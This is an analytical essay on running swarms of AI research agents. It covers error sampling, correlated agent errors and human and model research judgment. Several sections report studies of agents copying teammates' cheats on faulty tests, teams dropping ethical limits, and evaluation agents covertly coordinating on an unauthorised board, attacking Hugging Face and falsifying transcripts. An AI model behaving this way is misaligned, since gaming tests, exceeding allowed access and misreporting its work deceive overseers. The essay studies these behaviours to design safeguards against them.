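When a sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 5%. If more than 5% of all the claims were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors less than one time in 20. For any error-free sample, dividing three by the number of claims checked gives the approximate limit. With one error in the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%.

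A 5% limit still allows for nearly 50 false claims among the 1,000, and some claims matter far more than others. If a conclusion needs 20 separate claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, there's a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. So every claim that the main conclusion depends on needs checking, whatever the sample shows.

The calculation also assumes that the checker spots every error in the sample. If the checker catches only half of them, the limit doubles to nearly 10%. People can estimate the checker's catch rate by planting a few known errors in the sample and counting how many the checker finds.

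A pooled sample can hide a high error rate in one type of claim. If only 12 of the 60 claims are interpretations and all 12 look right, the upper limit on the error rate for interpretations alone is 22%. Given the *Kosmos* result, it would be sensible to sample interpretations more heavily and report their error rate separately.

The person has to draw the sample, and only once. The 5% figure is meaningless if the agents choose the claims or if somebody keeps drawing samples until one shows no errors. The sample also misses anything the reports leave out, such as a failed experiment, because it is drawn only from claims the reports make.

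The calculation fails most badly when errors come in groups. Suppose the 60 claims come from ten experiments, six from each, and a mistake in an experiment makes all six of its claims wrong. The person has then in effect checked only ten things, and the upper limit is 26%. If all ten experiments used data that one agent had cleaned, a mistake in the cleaning could make all 60 claims wrong. A checker who started from the cleaned data would find nothing wrong.

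## Errors and cheating that spread through a swarm

Five agents that start from the same badly cleaned data can agree on the same wrong conclusion. The more often agents make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

### How many independent opinions a swarm provides

Suppose *n* agents each estimate how many points admissions of ignorance rise without the reward for long answers. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the agents' total is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

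σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.

| Agents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
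| 10,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The result can never exceed 1/ρ, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 adds almost nothing. This limits how much the agents' agreement proves, but a larger swarm can still try many more ideas. If one agent finds a proof that Lean accepts, the others don't need to agree.

The formula assumes that the agents' errors are equally large, that every pair of agents has the same correlation, and that the person takes a simple average. The second assumption fails in real swarms, because agents that share a dataset tend to err together more than agents that don't. For yes-or-no votes, the formula describes how much the share of votes varies, not the chance that the majority is wrong. The correlation is also an average over many questions, and on a question where every agent relies on the same false premise, the whole swarm's answers are worth no more than one agent's.

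A correlation of 0.3 is realistic and may be too low. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors, measured against the majority view of 100 people, had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

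Some of those errors may only be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But even on the clearest items, where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason in writing made their errors more alike. The models are now fairly old, but newer ones may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

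Kohli's models came from different companies and answered separately. Copies of one model that share a workspace probably have more strongly correlated errors, because they also read one another's work.

### What agents do after a teammate cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

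In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled each entry accepted or rejected. Because the check relied on the faulty test, it accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

| What agents running GPT-5.6 Luna saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
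| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an audit had later un-accepted | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These rates come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The 94% and 4% rates come from live teams, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. But Vaid also planted cheats in the record, and a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

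Rejecting the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, which fits the effect of the note about acceptance. But agents could also see from the record that the cheat had worked when every honest attempt had failed. Without the labels, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 with them.

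Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the cheat was already listed as accepted in the record. A second warning reduced cheating further. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

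Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be a simple protection.

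Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of the other agents cheated after three rounds.

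The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating. In a network of this size, 11% is about 21 agents, and only six could see the planted cheat. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of those with an empty record did. The spread also depends heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the network experiment.

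These were all programming tasks that agents couldn't pass honestly, which probably makes cheating more tempting than it is in most research. But the run on admitting ignorance could be similar. If no single cause accounts for half of the drop, agents can't meet the brief's threshold honestly, and the first agent to report such a cause anyway will show the others how to cheat.

### Which models copy, and when copying dies out

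Most of Vaid's agents ran on one model, and other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

Cheating can spread even to models that seem immune. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models that learned to trick a testing program, then showed those models' code to 14 other models. With ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again with feedback.

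Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees *k* examples that passed the test. Let *a* be the chance that it cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and *s* its chance of solving the task honestly when none is. The share of cheats among passing solutions then changes from one round to the next by a factor of about

R = ka / s

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples, a 4% chance of copying and a 50% chance of honest success, R is 0.4, because honest solutions soon outnumber the cheats. If only 10% of honest attempts succeed on a harder task, R is 2. The formula assumes that agents sample examples at random and have fixed habits, which won't hold exactly in a swarm, but it explains why cheating is most likely to spread on the hard problems that people most want help with. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues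 also saw the justifications for cheats become more persuasive as one group of agents passed the cheats to the next.

### Organisations that achieve more and follow fewer rules

Teams can also overlook limits that a single agent would respect. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical limits. Ten of the tasks involved writing a consulting proposal and were based on US federal enforcement actions against companies. In one, the agents had to propose ways for a regional bank to grow its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

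The other two tasks asked for software. One program recommended news articles in a setting where misinformation attracted more views. The other worked within a tight budget to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Shen and colleagues scored the programs by running them. An AI judge scored the proposals, using a business rubric and an ethics rubric based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

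| Team's score minus single agent's | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents on the proposals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also scored teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task, and two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Teams therefore don't necessarily behave worse, but testing a model alone can't establish how a team of its copies will behave.

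The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical limits, so the agents doing those tasks never considered those limits. Agents that did raise concerns had little effect, because colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers inside the team often ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent approved a plan to maximise misinformation although it had written a more balanced program itself.

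A research swarm could lose a limit in the same way. The brief for the run on admitting ignorance rules out any cause whose removal makes the model refuse more questions it can answer. If a controller tells one agent only to find whatever restores the most admissions of ignorance, that agent may never learn about this limit. Copying every limit into each agent's instructions takes little effort and seems worth trying.

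Groups can lose facts as well as limits. In a test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running on most models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. More capable models may handle dissent better, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite. In that paper, larger models reached near-total consensus and hardly ever corrected errors.

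Agents can also sabotage one another deliberately, as some did when Anthropic gave them incompatible goals.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started them separately and intended to keep them isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and more than half of them joined the attack.

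Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that had been made impossible by mistake, much like the agents in Vaid's experiments. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

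The incident is weaker evidence than Vaid's experiments that cheating is contagious. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The investigators had too much material to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But the incident shows that telling agents to work alone, or assuming that they do, doesn't make their results independent. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so even the trace may not reveal who influenced whom.

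### Limiting the spread without losing the benefits

Cutting off all communication would make a team much less useful, as Gao and colleagues' comparison with a single agent suggested. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21.

The comparison favors the team, which used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw found. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a good reason to run some agents each way.

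Isolation can also make ordinary errors worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 set-ups with equal computing budgets. Teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis, to 70% worse, on step-by-step planning. The systems amplified errors 17.2 times when agents worked separately and their results were combined unchecked, but 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work.

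**Separate groups.** A swarm can be split into groups that share findings internally but not with one another. In the closest test, Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another, and 34% in networks with random links. The experiment was too small to tell whether that difference is real, and even the clustered networks had no fully separate groups. Fully separate groups should contain a cheat better, but they will repeat some of each other's work.

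**Reviewers built on different models.** Researchers have tested this remedy more directly, and the results are disappointing. If two checkers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

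*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured almost exactly those two correlations for pairs of open models from the same family and from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and only fell to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, it rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best model from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Accuracy should come first when choosing a reviewer, but a different model is still worth using if it is at least as accurate.

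Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A person asks two reviewers about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both reviewers accept both statements, they share at least one error. The check can't catch reviewers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they knew the code had passed the test. The strictest reviewers also rejected some honest solutions. Reviewers should therefore judge the work before seeing its score, and a person should check some of the rejections.

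**Replication without sight of earlier results.** An agent that doesn't know the first answer can't copy it, though it may still make the same mistake because of its training. None of the experiments above tested this directly. In Vaid's experiments, fresh agents rarely inherited a cheating habit, which is encouraging, but they were working on a new problem. Replication also gives up the benefits of sharing, so it makes most sense for the few results that a decision depends on. If the first agent and the replicator have a correlation of 0.3, their agreement counts as about 1.5 independent opinions.

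**Delayed sharing.** Agents could explore alone for a while, or the harness could hold back each result until it passes a separate check. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes a study of whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. The 17 experiments didn't test either. OpenAI merged insights from separate groups late in its Navier–Stokes run, but had no comparison group. Delay slows the team, especially when one agent's early discovery would save the others days of work.

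For the run on admitting ignorance, combining shared and separate work seems best. The five agents could work in two groups until the halfway checkpoint, sharing failures and raw data freely within each group. The harness would add a supposed cause to the shared record only after a separate evaluator had confirmed it on questions the agents hadn't seen. An agent running on another company's model could then use some of the 200 reserved GPU-hours to try to reproduce the main result without seeing the first answer.

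The brief already allows the answer "We found no such cause", but that alone is weak protection. Vaid's agents also had an honest alternative to cheating, and most stopped using it once the record showed a cheat as a success.

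## How reliable human judgment of research is

Hidden tests and blind replication can confirm a result, such as that a model admits ignorance again once it is no longer rewarded for long answers. But people still have to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the experiment was a sensible way to answer it, because no test settles either. Attempts to measure that judgment suggest it is less reliable than most experts would expect.

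### Taste and tacit knowledge

Researchers call this kind of judgment taste. LessWrong's wiki entry on *Research Taste* defines it as the intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the word mainly for choosing good problems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses it for any open-ended research decision with no obvious way to find the right answer, such as when to give up on a method. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The division is useful because agents may be much better at one of these than another.

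Taste is partly tacit knowledge, a broader idea that comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among thousands, for instance, without being able to explain how. Similarly, a researcher may feel that a chart looks wrong well before working out why. But some judgments of taste are easy to put into words, such as "somebody did this two years ago."

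### Copying a laser from written instructions

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories as they tried to build their own. In *The TEA Set*, published in 1974, he reported that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone. The physicists who succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a move between laboratories. Collins later added that learning from a go-between who had never built the laser didn't help.

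Secrecy explains some of this, since rival laboratories didn't volunteer everything they knew. But some know-how was missing from the instructions because nobody was aware of it. The wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and early builders who copied a working layout got this right without realising that it mattered. Once physicists understood the reason, they could write it down. So Collins's study shows that the people who write instructions may not know what they have left out, not that such knowledge can never be included.

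A research brief can leave out things its writer does by habit. A researcher who always reads a few raw replies before trusting an automatic score may never think to mention it. Examples such as working code from an earlier project or an old report with a colleague's corrections can supply some of what is missing.

Agents can copy a whole program, including its equivalent of the laser's short wire, so unspoken know-how is less of an obstacle to running a computer experiment than to building a laser. But they can't learn from the code when an experienced researcher would distrust its output.

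AI agents' reports leave out choices the agents didn't notice making. To look for these choices, a person can open the raw data and rerun a small part of the work, which is the closest equivalent to visiting a laboratory.

### Two committees, one pile of papers

Experts often disagree about the quality of the same document. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about roughly 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers gave much the same result.

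Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. If so, a person who has to cut a hundred agent reports down to five would be more reliable at discarding the worst than at choosing the best.

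### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Those reviewers judged finished papers. Proposals should be harder to judge, because nobody has seen the results yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals in AI safety, where much of the research is hard to check. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher).

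Four researchers independently scored each proposal and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Random choices would match half the time.

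| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion may not account for the whole rise from 53% to 68%, because agreement over all judgments was no higher after discussion than before. Agreement rose only where a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards. That covers about 60 comparisons, so the 68% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't produce the same gain, so the conversation itself probably added something.

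The recordings give some idea of why researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 23%, the researchers expected different results, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Another 17% arose because someone misread the proposal, 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work, and 6% because the text confused both researchers. So about a third of the disagreements might disappear if everyone read carefully and knew the literature.

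A person who directs a swarm can easily use this method by having two colleagues score the agents' proposals separately, talk for a few minutes and then record how sure they are. If neither is very sure afterwards, their preference probably isn't very reliable.

### What 77% agreement means

Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in many of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the total to 92. Other researchers agreed with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

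Because of this filtering, the 77% figure measures how well researchers agree on unusually easy comparisons, though the filtering is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs defensible labels. The benchmark contains fewer than 1% of the more than 14,000 possible pairs in which one researcher scored both proposals. Without the four proposals that appear most often, 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79 of them.

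The estimate may also be too low because some people score more harshly than others. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore compared one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

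None of these figures measures how often the researchers were right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher picks it with probability *q*, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for *q*, for researchers who do better than chance, gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

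Agreement of 53% then corresponds to being right 62% of the time, agreement of 68% to being right 80%, and agreement of 77% to being right 87%. So even the researchers' first impressions could contain some information.

That calculation depends heavily on the errors being unrelated, and these researchers came from the same small field. If their errors could be related in any way, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. When two people disagree about which of two proposals is better, exactly one is right, but when they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong. If A is the rate of agreement, their average accuracy is therefore between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. For 77% agreement, that is anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%.

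Finding out would require running the proposals, which Baig and colleagues didn't do. Earlier work suggests that running them could change the verdict. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes a blind comparison in which expert reviewers rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When researchers carried out both sets of ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

Baig and colleagues also list several attempts to replace raters with citation measures, such as how quickly a paper gathers citations. These measures give each paper a clear number, but popular subjects and well-known authors also attract citations, and an idea can be right long before anyone adopts it.

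### How models did on the same proposals

Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the 92 pairs, agreeing with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 58%, Claude Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking is not very reliable, and even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. The published scores only include models released through July 2026, so they leave out the strongest current ones.

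Against the rubric's instructions, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, Fable 5's judgments matched the researchers' only 31% of the time when it was given the question. On pairs written for different questions, they matched 69% of the time. This weakness looks fixable, because hiding the question raised five models' agreement with the researchers on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though with 18 pairs that is only a few more matches per model.

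Some of the gap may arise because the models give little weight to novelty, rather than because they can't recognize what researchers like. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance closely matched their own preferences but barely matched the researchers'. Their judgments of novelty matched the researchers' preferences moderately well (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51) but had little connection with their own. The labels don't show whether the researchers were right to care so much about novelty.

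A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments but the models could not. An author agreed in reply that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Both points are good, as people and models would both give more thought to a real decision about a month of computing.

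People can't always tell a model's proposal from a colleague's. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two model-written proposals to a real selection meeting, where the selectors believed people had written every proposal. One came last and the other 37th out of 74.

### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

Forecasts test judgment better than preferences do, because they can be checked against the results of the experiment. People have not done very well at them. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), human experts and language models saw two versions of a research abstract and had to pick the one with the real result. The experts were right 63.4% of the time and the models 81.4%. Experts who rated their own expertise highest on a given item were right 66.2% of the time.

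*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a harder version of the task, in which the forecaster sees two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. A model trained for this task picked the better idea in 64.4% of the language processing pairs, beating human experts by a large margin. o3, a frontier model at the time that had not been trained for the task, did no better than chance. The trained model also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas, so it wasn't simply remembering published results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to small models, which could cheaply shortlist an agent's ideas before anyone pays to test them.

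Current models can also forecast actual scores, though far from perfectly. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models, but not people, by giving them descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and that of the best forecast possible given random variation between runs.

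Someone who forecasts results well doesn't necessarily have good taste in experiments, because the most valuable experiment may be one whose result nobody can predict, and running one with a result everybody expects is usually a waste of time. But poor forecasts are a warning to anyone who rejects an agent's idea because it "obviously won't work."

### Where agents already match experts

On tasks with a clear score, the best agents now seem to design experiments at least as well as experienced people. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model. A model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, but a separate coding agent did all the programming, so skill at coding didn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one GPU, and the models were compared with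 the best human attempt.

The main measure is how much computing the model needs to match that standard. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run, while the experts cost $9,123.

The models' lead over people is narrower than it sounds. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way and has doubled about every 14.6 months. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, though none of the human submissions did either. People were also better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between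 identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Real research rarely comes with such a clear score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on those tasks. The drop could be chance because there were only four tasks, and the human baseline came from experts who could see the score. Still, it fits the general pattern that agents look less impressive as feedback gets worse.

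The evidence is weaker still when agents choose their own questions. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose 415 small experiments, forecast the results and rank them. Other agents then attempted every experiment. In 38% of cases, the agent's top-ranked experiment was the one that model auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick among five. But picking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest.

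Kanke's auditors were models, and no people did the same task, so these results can't show that a human researcher would have chosen better. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people by generating more than 90,000 proposals and checking how well they matched the ideas that researchers in four fields pursued. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level. The models often found the right topics and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete plan. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its source gave the worst marks to the proposals that no human paper resembled, which makes it more likely that those ideas were weak rather than original.

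### Whether variety and testing can replace taste

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* holds that research will go better if people keep adding their taste, tacit knowledge and values. Wen and colleagues, who ran the nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision, are less sure. They write that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it's debatable whether agents need taste or just diversity. Their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They also note that an elegant method can do worse than a plain one.

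Wen and colleagues have a strong case on gradable tasks. Suppose that one research direction in ten works, but three in ten work among those picked by a researcher with good taste. The researcher needs seven attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while agents choosing at random need 22. The 15 extra attempts hardly matter if each takes an hour of computing, but good taste is very valuable if each takes six months in a laboratory.

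The testing seems to matter more than the variety, though. In Chen and colleagues' study, neither a wider range of ideas nor experienced researchers' ideas raised the agents' scores. The agents may still have relied on human taste, because all the teams started by reading the literature, which is full of other people's judgments about what works. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy followed a single earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They did this only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

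People also chose the problems and benchmarks in both studies. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck will move from having ideas to designing evaluations. If so, human taste is still important, but earlier in the process, when somebody decides what a good result would be.

Fuzzy tasks are different because nobody can be sure which attempts succeeded. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of good results and 20% of bad ones, the accuracy implied earlier by 68% agreement. If ten of 100 randomly picked directions are good, the reviewer accepts eight good results and 18 bad ones. If picking with taste raises the number of good directions to 30, the reviewer accepts 24 good results and 14 bad ones. Taste therefore raises the share of accepted results that are good from 31% to 63%, while running another thousand random attempts would leave it at 31%.

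So the argument for human taste is strongest where that taste is hardest to verify. The calculation also assumes that the researcher who picks the directions and the reviewer who judges the results make unrelated mistakes. If one person does both, the same mistaken belief can lead them to choose a bad direction and then approve the result.

### Agents with taste, and people who slow things down

Agents may soon have better research judgment than the people who direct them. Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes a test in which Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had gone somewhat off course, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the person's actual choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures don't fairly compare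 researchers with models, because Anthropic picked moments where people did badly and used a Claude model as the judge. The improvement over five months is stronger evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments.

The TASTE author who replied to commenters expects models to get much better at judging research that is easy to verify, since developers can train them on the results. It is uncertain whether that skill will carry over to research that is hard to verify, and Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues on this question. Opus 5.5's lead on scored tasks is a reason to let agents choose more of the experiments on such tasks, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which safety problem matters most.

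*Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues that people should stay involved even if agents acquire taste, since nobody would hire a human researcher and then leave them without guidance or checks for months or years. This is a sensible argument for supervision, but it doesn't depend on people having better taste than the agents. A manager can usefully check the work of a researcher who has better judgment, because even excellent researchers make mistakes or drift from what their employer needs.

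The other objection is that human involvement slows research down, so laboratories that remove people will overtake those that don't. The agenda concedes that this may happen but argues that a small early deviation can grow into a large error or a hidden flaw in a future model. That is plausible, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, guidance at six well-chosen points produced better papers than no guidance. But if small deviations can have large and unpredictable effects, people will find it hard to know which ones to correct.

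One commenter on the agenda compared the person supervising the agents to a journal editor, who can't read every experiment closely and needs signals about where to look. The commenter also warned against intervening only to eliminate anomalies, because major changes in science often begin with them. An unexpected result from a swarm may come from a bug or from agents cheating, or it may be the most interesting finding in the run. People will often learn more by spending a few hours reproducing the result than from an expert's first reaction.

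## Choosing what to launch next

When a run ends, a person can reproduce an unexpected result, continue the same line of work, scale it up, branch out or stop. Suppose the main finding about admitting ignorance has held up on the reserved questions: removing the reward for long answers restores 14 of the 20 lost points. The agents' report ends with a list of suggested experiments, and the person has another 1,000 GPU-hours to use.

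### Five choices and what settles each

| Choice | Question that settles it | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Could the next experiment change what anyone does? | A written prediction, and the result that would close the question |
| Replicate | How much work will rest on this result? | An estimate of how likely it is to be wrong |
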